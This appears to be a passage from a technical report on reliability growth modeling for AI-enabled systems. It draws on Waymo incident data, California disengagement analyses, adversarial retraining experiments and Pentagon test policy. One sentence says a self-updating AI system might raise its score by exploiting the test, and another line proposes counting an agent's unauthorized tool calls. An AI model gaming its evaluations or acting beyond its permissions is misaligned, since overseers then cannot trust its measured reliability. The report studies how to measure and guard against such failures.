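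Suppose 40 of 100 incidents came in the two school months before the fix and 60 in the eight after it. The monthly count would have fallen from 20 to 7.5, a drop of more than 60 percent, even though most incidents came after the fix. If all 60 came in the first four months after the fix, the drop over those months would have been only 25 percent. If the fleet was growing, both figures would understate the improvement per mile.

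According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. The article also notes that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a lack of violations, because a violation may go uncited if the bus has no camera.

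In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, the software version involved in each incident, and a dated description of every relevant design change since March 2020. With this data, an analyst could calculate violations per encounter for each software version and see how the November update changed that rate.

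The assistant chief of the school district's police made a different comparison, saying that about 98 percent of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. This fairly describes what the public expects a correction to do, though it is harsh on Waymo, because one software system was driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its first evaluation, far more than any person drives.

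### Changing something other than the model

Engineers can make a model's failures rarer without retraining it. Waymo did this, at least at first, for two later problems. Its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, so the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. According to NHTSA, all affected vehicles had these changes by April 20, 2026. NHTSA also records that Waymo's cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, so the company restricted freeway driving until it could develop a software remedy.

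A narrower operating envelope works even before anyone is sure what caused a failure. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the construction-zone failures to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, to not recognizing the zones, or to both. Those explanations call for different software changes, but a car that stays off freeways can't enter a freeway construction zone for either reason.

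The supply vehicle's program could stop driving it at dusk. Suppose dusk accounts for 60 of the vehicle's 600 hours and four of its six misses. Excluding those hours lowers the miss rate from 10 to 3.7 per 1,000 hours. This drop comes from changing the operating profile, so it does not count as reliability growth. A commander who needs supplies at dusk may also refuse the restriction.

A rule around the model can preserve more of the vehicle's usefulness. Engineers might make the vehicle slow to walking pace whenever a laser scanner registers something on the track that the detector has not identified. They can read the rule, test its boundaries and list the situations in which it acts. However, the vehicle will slow down needlessly more often, and the rule does nothing if the scanner also misses the soldier.

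A new sensor, such as a thermal camera, can supply information that retraining cannot. But it needs its own mounting, its own training images and probably its own detector, each of which adds failure modes, and heavy rain might degrade both cameras at once.

Handover to a person works only if the vehicle requests help, and a soldier the detector misses won't trigger a request. In the January school-bus incident, the car sent a question to a person, who gave the wrong answer. A program that relies on handover should test the person, the question and the video link together, and count a wrong answer as a system failure.

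| Corrective action | What engineers must know first | How far side effects can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Which images to add | Potentially every output of the model | Rechecking all conditions |
| Add a rule around the model | A signal that should trigger the rule | Situations in which the rule acts | Needless stops or slowing |
| Narrow the operating envelope | Where or when failures happen, not why | Routes and schedules | Lost use |
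| Add a sensor | That the missing information exists | Sensor processing and everything that uses it | Equipment, data and new failure modes |
| Hand over to a person | When the vehicle should ask | The person's workload and response time | Staff, delay and human error |

These actions often work best in sequence. A program can restrict the vehicle on the day it finds a serious failure, retrain the detector over the following weeks, and lift the restriction once the new version has passed its tests. If managers lift the restriction before those tests, they are assuming a fix effectiveness that nobody has measured.

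### Whether to restart the test count

After each fix, developers have to decide how much of their earlier testing still counts. A company that has driven a million miles and corrected every failure along the way will want to count every mile, but Koopman and colleagues argue that it usually shouldn't. They call the approach "fly-fix-fly," after the aviation practice of operating a system and fixing problems as they appear. They agree that it can improve safety, especially if the system is nearly perfect to begin with and the fixes don't substantially alter it, but they object to using the process as proof that the result is safe.

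A developer can explain away any number of failures by saying that engineers have fixed them. To be credible, the developer would have to show that the engineers found the real cause of essentially every failure, which is especially difficult if they fixed it by retraining a model. The developer would also have to show that few new kinds of failure remain, which is unlikely when there is a long tail of rare ones.

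A fix can also introduce new faults. Koopman and colleagues conclude that if field testing is the only evidence that it hasn't, the count of test hours has to restart from zero after every bug fix. The supply vehicle's zero-failure test takes about 805 hours. If the program drives 400 hours a month and retrains the detector monthly, no version will finish the test.

Growth models avoid the restart by pooling failures from successive versions. This is reasonable for estimating a trend in progress, but it counts tests of versions that have since been replaced. A development program can use the pooled curve to decide whether it is on schedule and still need to test the final version to show that the software meets the requirement.

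An engineer might object that the strict rule discards good evidence. Retraining the detector doesn't change the brake seals, so the hours on the seals should still count. Even this needs a check, because a detector that causes more needless stops will wear out the brakes faster. Regression suites, the saved tests that engineers rerun on every version, can also show that much of the old behavior survives.

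Koopman and colleagues' position is compatible with this reply, because they accept that rigorous engineering analysis can supplement field testing. They reject only the assumption, without evidence, that a fix has introduced no new faults. Pan and colleagues similarly want teams to document each change to a model, prompt, tool or policy and retest the affected parts, because evidence from the previous configuration may no longer be valid. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which parts a change affects. Engineers can justify a short list of affected parts for a rule that acts only at dusk, but after retraining a detector they should start by assuming that any output may have changed.

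Engineers can replay last year's images through a new detector overnight, whereas they can't test a new rubber seal on last year's cold mornings. If they have recordings of 60,000 independent encounters with people, drawn from normal use, they can test each version of the detector on all of them. The recordings remain good evidence as long as the cameras stay the same and nobody has used those encounters for training or for choosing between versions.

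The engineers don't even have to review every encounter again. A person whom the new version misses is either one the old version also missed or a regression, so

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + regression rate

Suppose earlier tests showed that the old version misses at most 1 person in 1,000. The engineers replay 3,000 new encounters, have people examine only those where the two versions disagree, and find no regressions. With 95 percent confidence, the regression rate is then at most about 1 in 1,000, so the new version misses at most about 2 in 1,000. After five such updates, the limit would be 6 in 1,000, with less overall confidence because each step has its own chance of error. Evidence can carry over from one version to the next, but it weakens with each update, so the program eventually needs another full test.

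Replay tests only the detector. If the new version detects a person later than the old one did, the vehicle brakes later, and from then on its camera records images that the old recording doesn't contain. Testers need a simulator or a real drive to learn whether the vehicle stops in time. The recordings also become less useful as tests with repeated use, because a team that corrects every miss it finds in them gradually fits the detector to the test. The program should keep adding encounters and withhold some from the developers.

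Conservative Bayesian inference can carry over evidence from the whole vehicle, much as it does when the vehicle moves to a second city. But assessors would have to state how confident they are that the new version is no worse than the old one, and a team that has just retrained its detector would have trouble justifying high confidence.

All of these methods require the test log to record the exact version in use during every failure and every hour of exposure. Pan and colleagues suggest including the model version in the statistical model of failures, so that analysts can compare failure rates before and after a corrective action. For systems that keep learning in use, they would treat every retained update as a new version that must qualify again.

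A program can also retrain less often. If it collects fixes and releases a new detector every three months instead of every month, each version gets 1,200 hours of driving instead of 400, which is enough for the 805-hour test. But known failures then stay in the vehicle longer, so the program may have to restrict the vehicle's use in the meantime.

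## What growth models have shown on AI systems so far

Engineers retrain a learned component many times during development, so any growth curve for it combines failures from many versions. Statisticians have still fitted such curves to failure data from self-driving cars, an image classifier and simulated perception software.

Hong and colleagues regard AI reliability as mainly a software problem and argue that engineers can apply the growth models they already use for software to AI. Most of these models treat failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, as Crow-AMSAA does, but with differently shaped curves.

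They also warn that an AI system's reliability may level off below 1, because the system depends more on its surroundings than ordinary software does and its algorithm may contain errors that nobody can remove. Models of ordinary software usually assume that reliability approaches 1, or perfection, as testing continues indefinitely. As a remedy, they point to a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen, who added together two independent streams of failures, one whose rate falls as engineers fix problems and one whose rate stays constant.

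The constant stream has the same effect as A-modes in PM2, except that no manager decided to leave these failures unfixed. Extending the supply vehicle's Crow-AMSAA curve from 1,000 test hours to 10,000 gave a forecast MTBF of 737 hours, but if two failures per 1,000 hours come from a constant stream, the MTBF can never exceed 500 hours. The vehicle's record doesn't rule out such a stream, which would produce one failure on average in the last 500 test hours, when the vehicle had two.

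Hong and colleagues also propose splitting the failure rate into the rate at which disruptive events occur, such as unfamiliar objects or bad sensor data, and the chance that each event causes a failure. This would address one of the main weaknesses of growth curves for learned components, but analysts would need to record the disruptive events as well as the failures.

### Two years of disengagements in California

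The main dataset comes from California, where companies may test self-driving cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat. They must report each disengagement, whether the car's software or the driver starts it. Before December 2017 they reported only monthly totals, and from then on they gave exact dates. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) fitted growth models to the first two years of dated reports from four companies that had tested extensively.

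| Company | Test cars | Miles driven | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.08 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.12 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.23 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.59 |

Waymo had the most disengagements and the lowest rate, so a ranking by raw counts would have put it last. The model therefore uses mileage as exposure. The expected number of disengagements for one car on day t is

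λ₀(t) × x(t)

where x(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the fleet's rate per 1,000 miles. Companies reported mileage by the month, so the researchers spread each month's total evenly over its days.

The rate λ₀ depends on the calendar date, whereas the failure intensity in Crow-AMSAA depends on accumulated test time. A falling λ₀ means the fleet had fewer disengagements per mile later in the study, whatever the cause.

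The researchers fitted three standard software reliability curves (Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull) and a spline, which can bend several times and isn't tied to a particular pattern of growth. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

According to the best of the three standard curves for each company, the rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 per 1,000 miles at Waymo, from 0.2 to 0.05 at Cruise, and from 10 to 0.1 at Pony AI. It stayed at about 0.6 at Zoox. The researchers concluded that self-driving cars had become more reliable overall.

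Pony AI's hundredfold improvement depends heavily on its starting point. In the first 200 days, all its disengagements came from two cars that each drove about 10 miles a day. Together they covered roughly 4,000 miles, or 2 percent of the company's total. None of the standard curves fit Pony AI's record well, and the uncertainty around the spline was wide.

The study also tested whether some cars in a fleet had more disengagements than others after allowing for mileage. It found almost no difference, as one would expect if the cars in each fleet ran much the same software.

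### Allowing for uneven months

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues reanalyzed the same 479 disengagements with a simpler model. They added up each company's disengagements and miles by month and assumed that the rate per mile changes by a constant percentage each month:

expected disengagements in month t = miles in month t × e^(a + bt)

A negative b means the rate is falling. They then checked whether the counts vary only as much as a Poisson process allows, as most growth models assume.

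In a Poisson process, the variance of a count equals its mean. Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month. If its mileage and underlying rate had never changed, the standard deviation would have been three, and nearly all months would have had between 3 and 15. Counts that vary more than this are overdispersed. Analysts measure the excess by comparing each month's count with the count the model predicts:

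φ = [Σ (observed − expected)² / expected] / (number of months − 2)

The 2 is there because the model estimates two numbers, a and b, for each company. If the counts follow a Poisson process, φ (phi) should be close to 1. If φ is 2, the variance is twice what a Poisson process would produce, and 100 events provide about as much information about the trend as 50 would in a Poisson process. Pan and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the standard error of each trend by the square root of φ. The ranges below are based on their corrected standard errors.

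| Company | Change in rate per month | φ | Approximate 95 percent range for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2% | 2.03 | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | −7% | 1.09 | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | −14% | 2.99 | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | +1% | 1.12 | −4% to +5% |

Only the declines for Cruise and Pony AI can be distinguished from no change. Waymo's range over 24 months runs from a drop of about 70 percent to a rise of nearly 30 percent. Pan and colleagues recommend that a program with a result like Waymo's keep monitoring and not report progress.

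This doesn't quite contradict the earlier study. According to its published parameters, the Gompertz curve fitted to Waymo's data gives a rate that rises for about eight months and then falls, a pattern that a constant monthly percentage can't describe. But the difference between the two analyses shows how much a finding of growth can depend on the chosen curve, even with 224 events and 2.7 million miles.

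The correction for overdispersion widens the ranges without explaining the extra variation. Pan and colleagues suggest that disengagements may cluster in certain months, or that the routes or the makeup of the fleets changed. In the earlier study, the spline beat the best standard curve by 13 AIC points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI, the two companies with high values of φ. It made almost no difference for Cruise and Zoox, where φ was near 1. The rates at Waymo and Pony AI therefore seem to have fluctuated in ways that no simple growth curve captures. Since the cars within each fleet hardly differed, the cause was probably something they shared, such as a software release or a new area of operation.

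Cruise provides the best evidence of growth among the four. Its decline appears in both analyses, its monthly counts vary about as much as expected, and its range excludes zero by a wide margin. Pony AI's decline is also statistically clear, but its 43 events include those from the two cars that barely drove.

Overdispersion means the usual confidence bounds on a defense program's growth curve may be too narrow. The supply vehicle's estimated MTBF of 215 hours had a lower bound of 136 hours, but the calculation assumed a Poisson process. If the vehicle's failures cluster on foggy mornings or after each software update, the true uncertainty is larger. With only ten failures, the dispersion parameter φ would also be hard to estimate.

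### What a disengagement measures

A clear decline in disengagements may not mean that failures have declined. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have driven safely, and an inattentive one may fail to take over after a dangerous error. Pan and colleagues note that the count excludes hazardous behavior when nobody takes over.

The number of disengagements can therefore fall while the cars stay the same. For example, a fleet might make 100 dangerous errors per 100,000 miles in each of two years. Drivers might step in for 80 of them in the first year but only 50 in the second, because they trust the cars more. Disengagements would then fall by more than a third, while the errors that nobody stops would rise from 20 to 50.

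Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, expect that as driving software improves, drivers will tend to trust the car more, pay less attention and become less able to intervene when they need to. They call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat disengagements per mile as a measure of safety, partly because companies would then have a reason to improve the number instead of the car. To use the data properly in a safety argument, an analyst would have to examine how the software, the drivers and any separate safety systems changed together.

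The rates are also a poor basis for comparing companies. Zoox had seven times Waymo's rate, but some of the difference may come from Zoox testing in downtown San Francisco. The data don't include the type of road or the speed at each event.

Researchers often accept the disengagement rate as a proxy for reliability because they have few alternatives. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), for example, uses it to work out how to plan tests. Collisions are closer to what people care about, but they are much rarer, and responsibility can be hard to determine. Pan and colleagues advise against pooling collisions with disengagements unless the model accounts for severity.

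The supply vehicle program's reviewers can do better than this by using their random sample of recordings to estimate what share of errors the safety operator catches and whether that share is changing.

These fleet studies don't show how well today's self-driving cars perform, because even the 2026 reanalysis uses records that end in November 2019. Driverless cars can't have driver takeovers, so researchers will need a different definition of failure to extend the curves to them. They will also need exposure data. Outsiders don't have that data for Waymo's school-bus incidents, for example.

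### How well the models forecast

A growth model that fits past data may still predict badly. Zhao, Robu and colleagues tested this on 51 months of Waymo's California reports, which contain 528 disengagements. They ran eight software reliability growth models, including Duane's. After each disengagement, each model predicted how far the cars would drive before the next one, using only the earlier data.

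Waymo reported monthly totals for much of this period, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random points within each month. They repeated this to check whether the placement affected the results.

If a model's predictions are well calibrated, the next disengagement should come before the predicted median distance about half the time. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and Musa-Okumoto was the closest to being well calibrated. The researchers then corrected each model for its past errors. This removed most of the bias from most models but made Musa-Okumoto slightly worse. After correction, most of the models gave a current median distance to the next disengagement of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

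This predictive success supports their view that growth models can help managers plan tests, but each forecast covers only the next disengagement. In the two years that Hong, Min and colleagues studied, Waymo drove about 3,700 miles a day in California and had a disengagement about every three days, so a manager would quickly discover if a software update had made things worse. The same fleet would take about 74 years on average to encounter an event that happens once in 100 million miles.

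The delay matters because a growth model's forecast stays the same after an update until the next failure, even if the new version fails far more often than the old one. For this reason, Zhao, Robu and colleagues consider growth models unsuitable for deciding whether a system meets a requirement that failures be very rare, however accurate the models' earlier forecasts have been. In a 2025 review, Zhao and colleagues add that such models "cannot be trusted a priori" and can occasionally be badly wrong even on systems where they have generally been accurate.

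Longer forecasts also depend on the choice of curve. In the study by Hong, Min and colleagues, the Gompertz and Musa-Okumoto curves fitted Waymo's data almost equally well, with AIC scores of 2,769.70 and 2,769.78. But the total number of disengagements levels off under Gompertz and grows without limit under Musa-Okumoto.

The published Gompertz parameters imply that a car driving 1,000 miles every day would have about 60 disengagements during the two-year study and only about 26 more after that, however long it kept driving. Two years after the study, its disengagement rate would be about 0.01 per 1,000 miles. A Musa-Okumoto curve that fell from 0.1 to 0.05 during the study would be at 0.033 by then, about three times as high. The two years of data don't favor either forecast. Waymo's record thus supports the National Research Council panel's doubts about long-range prediction, and extends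 them to a learned system.

Predictions for new conditions have even less support. Cruise's curve describes the streets, routes and drivers Cruise had at the time. The model contains no variable for the type of road, so an analyst can't adjust the curve for a different city. These fits usefully describe a trend under one operating profile and, with regular checking, can forecast a few events ahead under the same profile.

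### A classifier retrained under attack

In laboratory experiments, researchers can record the conditions that are missing from the California data. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (Zheng, Clark and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Faddi and colleagues on a neural network that sorts small color images into ten classes.

The researchers trained the network on 50,000 images until it was about 70 percent accurate. They used another 10,000 to make adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. One method shifts every pixel in whichever direction increases the network's error, and the other does this in several smaller steps. They mixed the altered images with clean ones, counted the network's mistakes and retrained it on the mixture. They then attacked it again, repeating the process for up to about 30 rounds.

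They then fitted growth models with covariates, which are recorded conditions that may affect the number of failures. In these models, each failure still waiting to be found has some chance of appearing in each round. If the baseline chance is h and the covariates multiply the intensity of testing by g, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − h)^g

If the baseline chance is 10 percent, doubling the intensity raises it to 19 percent. The covariates included attack strength, the mix of the two methods and the learning rate, which sets how much each retraining step changes the weights. Pan and colleagues report that such covariates helped the models track the failures. The network's accuracy could fall and then recover as the attacks and retraining continued.

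This improves on a curve that depends only on time. If mistakes become rarer because the attacks were weaker that round, a model with attack strength as a covariate can account for it, whereas an ordinary growth curve would show an improvement in the system's reliability. The supply vehicle's analysts could also include light level and encounters per hour as covariates.

The model also estimates the total number of failures that endless testing would reveal, and this estimate is its weak point. For ordinary code, the total might correspond to a finite number of bugs, but here the failures are misclassified images, and an attacker can always make more. Retraining may also cause regressions. The fitted total may help the curve match 30 rounds of data, but engineers shouldn't treat it as a count of problems left to fix. The experiment also covers only one network and two related kinds of attack,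 so it provides little evidence of how the network would perform against a third kind or in fog.

### Errors that spread between modules

A self-driving car's software works in stages, and a mistake in one can cause a mistake in the next. If a camera-based detector misses a truck, the module that works out the truck's position may fail a moment later, and an analyst who treats the two errors as independent will count one problem twice.

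Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, model this directly. (Their lead author is Fenglian Pan; Rong Pan led the California reanalysis.) In their model, the error rate of a later module at time t is

λ₀ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tⱼ))

where λ₀ is the module's own constant error rate, and the sum runs over the earlier errors of the modules that feed it, at times tⱼ. Each of these errors raises the rate by α, and the effect fades at a speed set by β. The record doesn't show which errors a module inherited, so the fitting method estimates the probability for each one.

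In one numerical example, a module makes 0.5 errors of its own per unit of time. Two modules that feed it each make 0.2, and each of those errors triggers 0.3 further errors in it on average. These triggered errors add 0.12 per unit of time, about a fifth of the module's total. If engineers corrected both upstream modules, this module's error rate would fall by a fifth without any change to the module itself. A program that calculates fix effectiveness separately for each module could easily attribute that improvement to the wrong fix.

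The team also ran a driving simulator in which a camera detector and a laser detector feed a module that locates objects. They injected errors into the detectors at rates meant to resemble snow, rain and fog, and ran each scenario 30 times for 200 seconds each. They used the first 180 seconds to predict the number of errors in the last 20. For comparison, they fitted a constant rate and the Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz curves, all of which treat the modules as independent.

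The independent models predicted about as well as the new one when the bad weather lasted for the whole run, but clearly worse when it came in two bursts, from 50 to 100 seconds and from 150 to 200. The constant-rate model did worse because the 180 seconds of data include only 80 seconds of bad weather, while the 20 seconds to predict are all bad weather. If errors happened only in bad weather, this model would predict fewer than half of those that occurred. An earlier paper from 2024, also led by Fenglian Pan, likewise found that independent models fit such data less well.

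These results are good evidence against assuming that modules fail independently when conditions come and go. They are weaker evidence about reliability growth, because nobody fixes anything during a 200-second run. The model also assumes that each module's own error rate is constant and that errors pass only from one stage to the next. The team justifies the constant rate by citing strict safety standards such as ISO 26262, but this justification is not very convincing for a detector whose performance changes with the scene. The team acknowledges that the approach still needs testing on real operational data.

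### New meanings for old terms, and the missing records

Pan and colleagues think that most established reliability methods still work for AI if engineers reinterpret three basic terms.

| Term | Usual meaning for hardware | Proposed meaning for AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Correct a part or its design | Retrain the model, revise its policy or tighten the limits on what it may do | Retraining can change behavior that engineers meant to keep |
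| Stress | Heat, vibration or load | Altered inputs, unbalanced training data, changed source documents or malicious content | Engineers rarely know how failures under stress relate to failures in normal use |
| Exposure | Hours, miles or cycles | Miles, hours spent on tasks, or calls to software tools | One task or call may be far harder than another |

Exposure is the easiest of the three to adapt, and the California study shows that it can work. For an AI agent that runs other programs, testers could measure unauthorized actions per 1,000 tool calls. They would have to define an unauthorized action before the test and record every call, including the ones that caused no trouble.

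Treating retraining as a repair is harder to accept, because retraining is much less predictable than changing a seal. Pan and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they want independent tests of each update, including those an AI system makes to itself. A system that updates itself might score higher on a task only because it has found a way to exploit the test.

The lack of data on AI reliability is a more basic obstacle, and Zheng and colleagues set up DR-AIR, a public repository, to address it. Data is scarce because developers have tended to put accuracy and speed first, companies keep their failure records private, and universities often lack the equipment to produce their own data. The repository contains the California records, laboratory tests of classifiers, results from simulated perception systems and reports of AI incidents.

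Hong and colleagues reviewed 126 AI incident reports and judged that 72 concerned reliability. Of those 72, 29 (40 percent) involved deaths or injuries. That percentage can't be applied to AI failures in general, because the collection comes mainly from news reports and serious harm is more likely to make the news. As Zheng and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many systems were in use or how many incidents went unreported, so the reports can be used to suggest causes but not to calculate a failure rate.

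For AI agents, Pan and colleagues found many controlled tests but no long-term field record suitable for a growth model. Most of the tests use simulated tasks or faults the researchers created. The record they want would list each failure with its severity, the amount of use, the operating conditions and the corrective action. It would also give the exact versions of the model, tools and settings, the contents of the agent's memory and its connections to other agents.

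Even the California fits lack much of this. They don't include software versions, so they can't show whether Cruise's decline followed a particular update, a change of route or a change in how its drivers behaved.

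## Writing the reliability plan for a system with a learned component

A defense program can avoid the gaps in California's records because it decides before testing what its testers will write down. It makes most of those decisions in an engineering plan and a test and evaluation master plan. The Pentagon's rules on growth curves and its rules on testing AI are in separate documents, so a program whose system includes a learned component has to combine them.

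### What the Pentagon asks for in late 2026

The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), still requires reliability growth curves. A program's lead engineer must draw a planning curve with intermediate goals for each reliability threshold, and the program tracks its progress in tests of the complete system. If one curve can't adequately describe the whole system, engineers should also draw curves for critical subsystems. Subsystem curves suit a vehicle whose brakes and detector fail for very different reasons.

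DOT&E's reliability growth guidance sorts systems into three categories. Hardware-only systems include bullets and protective equipment. Hybrid systems, such as aircraft, ships and complicated ground vehicles, depend on both hardware and software for their critical functions. Software-intensive systems either have no hardware or have hardware so redundant that software limits reliability. Hardware-only and hybrid programs need a planning curve, while software-intensive programs can instead use a tracking curve, which plots failures as they occur.

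The supply vehicle is a hybrid of hardware and software, so its program would also need rules for separating hardware failures from software failures, and a plan for regression testing each software fix. The guidance doesn't mention AI. Under its categories, failing to detect a soldier would presumably count as a software failure, like any other bug.

This guidance no longer has official force. It came from a guidebook series, and the Pentagon cancelled the last edition in December 2024 when it issued Department of Defense Manual 5000.100, *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024). Under the manual, a test plan must cover the reliability of hardware and software and include a growth strategy, but the paragraph on reliability doesn't prescribe a model. DOT&E still had the cancelled edition on its website in July 2026, so a program could easily cite it by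 mistake. The handbook that explains PM2 is current, but its cover carries a warning not to cite it as a requirement.

For AI, the main document is the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems but excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning. It doesn't cover MTBF or reliability growth, and uses "growth" only for the test dataset, which should become more comprehensive over time. It lists "reliable" as one of five ethical principles, but describes it in terms of well-defined uses, testing within those uses and consistent outputs, not a failure rate.

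The manual's standard measures for a model are accuracy, precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects that the model finds). None accounts for exposure, so none gives a failure rate in use. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance.

These measures supplement those in Manual 5000.100, so a program with a learned component still needs a growth strategy. The AI manual doesn't explain how to write one.

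The Department of Defense also published two nonbinding guidebooks in 2025. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* warns that frequent configuration changes make it harder to generalize from particular tests. Its table of contents lists no section on reliability growth. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* has a section titled "Quantified Risks and Autonomy Performance Growth Curves." Performance is broader than reliability, so a program that uses such a curve should specify whether it shows failures per hour or something else, such as the share of tasks completed.

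The Department of War's (formerly Department of Defense's) *DoW Issuances* still listed the engineering instruction as in force and unchanged in September 2026, and its *DoW Manuals & Publications* included both manuals in July. However, a new joint process for setting requirements replaced the old one in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university. Programs should therefore check that their reliability threshold, and the operating profile behind it, are still current.

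### One test, several failure rates

Suppose the supply vehicle begins a new series of tests with one frozen version of its detector, version A. In 400 hours it has 10 failures from hardware or conventional software and 6 perception failures, in which the vehicle acts wrongly because of what the detector did or didn't report. Only 40 of the 400 hours are dusty, but 5 of the 6 perception failures happen during those hours.

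The whole vehicle has 16 failures in 400 hours, an MTBF of 25 hours. If the program counts failures separately by source and condition, the MTBF is 40 hours for hardware and conventional software, 360 hours for perception in clear air, and 8 hours for perception in dust.

Now suppose a unit will use the vehicle in a region where half of its operations are dusty. The expected failure rate is

1/40 + 0.5 × 1/360 + 0.5 × 1/8 ≈ 0.089 failures per hour

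and the MTBF is about 11 hours, less than half the figure from the test, where only one hour in ten was dusty.

The calculation assumes that dust affects only perception, but dust also clogs filters and wears bearings. If three of the ten hardware failures had come in the 40 dusty hours, the MTBF in the new region would be about 9 hours. The program should therefore record the conditions of every failure, not just detector failures.

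The failures are very unlikely to have clustered in dust by chance. If dust made no difference, at least five of six perception failures would occur in the dusty tenth of the test in only about one of every 18,000 such tests. This assumes that the five failures are independent. If they all happened on one afternoon behind the same truck, they would be much weaker evidence.

It is far less certain how much worse the detector is in dust. The best estimate is that it fails 45 times as often per hour, but the 95 percent interval is from about 5 to more than 2,000. The interval for the vehicle's MTBF in the new region is roughly 6 to 24 hours, and most of that uncertainty comes from having only five failures in dust.

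### A growth curve for the parts with faults

The ten hardware and conventional software failures belong on a growth curve, because engineers can usually find and correct their causes. With an initial MTBF of 40 hours, a management strategy of 0.95 and the historical average fix effectiveness of 0.70, the growth potential is about 119 hours. A goal between roughly 70 and 95 hours is within the range the Pentagon's handbook recommends.

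For this part of the plan, DOT&E's guidance sensibly recommends that the program justify its assumed fix effectiveness, use the same scoring criteria for planning and tracking, and budget time and money to make corrections and confirm that they work. The program can also draw one curve for mission aborts and another for less serious failures of essential functions, which happen more often and so show a trend sooner.

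Engineers can count a perception failure on the growth curve if they trace it to an ordinary fault, such as a lens washer too weak to clear caked dust, and define the failure mode before they fix it. The program should also publish a list of every failure it moves from the detector's record to the curve. Otherwise, it could keep moving failures until both the record and the curve look good.

The split also helps managers decide where to spend money. Hardware and conventional software cause 10 of the 16 failures in the 400-hour test, but in the dustier region, improving perception would help more. If the program spent years on hardware and conventional software and reached their full growth potential of 119 hours, the vehicle's MTBF in that region would rise only from 11 hours to 14. If engineers instead made perception in dust as reliable as it is in clear air, and did nothing else, the MTBF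 would rise to 36 hours.

### A table for the detector

The detector's record should be a table with a row for each combination of model version and condition. Suppose the engineers retrain the detector on dusty images and drive the new version, B, for 60 hours in clear air and 40 in dust.

| Version | Condition | Hours | Perception failures | MTBF | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
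| A | Clear air | 360 | 1 | 360 hours | 65 to 14,000 hours |
| A | Dust | 40 | 5 | 8 hours | 3.4 to 25 hours |
| B | Clear air | 60 | 0 | No estimate | Above 16 hours |
| B | Dust | 40 | 2 | 20 hours | 5.5 to 165 hours |

In the actual plan, the table should also give the number of people and obstacles the vehicle encountered.

Version B looks better in dust, with two failures to A's five, but the evidence is weak. If both versions failed equally often, B would have two or fewer of the seven failures about 23 percent of the time. B had no failures in clear air, but that result is consistent with B being 20 times worse than A. A manager who saw only "dust MTBF up from 8 hours to 20, no failures in clear air" would probably be too confident.

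Estimating an MTBF to within roughly a factor of two in either direction takes about ten failures. At version A's rates, ten failures take 80 hours of driving in dust but 3,600 hours in clear air. The program can do enough driving to measure the detector well in dust, where it performs poorly, but not in clear air, where the program will also need evidence from recordings.

Each extra condition leaves less data in each row. If the team divided version A's results by dust, light, rain and terrain, with two levels of each, it would have 16 cells for six failures, and at least ten cells would have no failures. The plan should name in advance a few conditions that engineers expect to matter, and leave the rest for investigation.

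Statistical models can supplement a row that has little data with information from similar rows. Department of Defense Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), encourages Bayesian and similar methods to make better use of data from several kinds of test. For version B in clear air, though, such a model would have to assume that retraining left B much like A, which is what the program needs to check. The plan should therefore show the raw counts beside any modeled figure.

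The same instruction requires reviewing accepted test data that later hardware or software changes may have affected. For the detector, version A's rows stay in the table as history, and the program must give a reason before counting any of them as evidence for version B.

A regression suite provides some of the missing evidence. The supply vehicle's suite could hold recordings of all six perception failures, along with several thousand encounters that version A handled correctly. Most of these encounters should follow the expected mix of conditions, with extra recordings from dust. After each retraining, the team reports, separately for clear air and dust, how many cases the new version corrected and how many it newly got wrong. A new failure to detect a person within stopping distance should block the release until someone has reviewed the failure.

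The program also needs an independent test dataset that developers never receive. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires operational testers to have one, and it must share no examples with the other datasets. It should include examples unlike the training data. For the supply vehicle, these might be smoke, snow blowing across the track, or a kind of dust from another region.

### Limits, monitors and retests

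The program also has to decide how the vehicle should behave in dust until a better detector is ready. It could set an operating envelope that allows full speed only when an instrument independent of the detector measures visibility above 200 meters. If the vehicle halts below that limit, its MTBF is about 36 hours. But it can then do only half of its job in the dustier region, and the plan should state this next to the MTBF.

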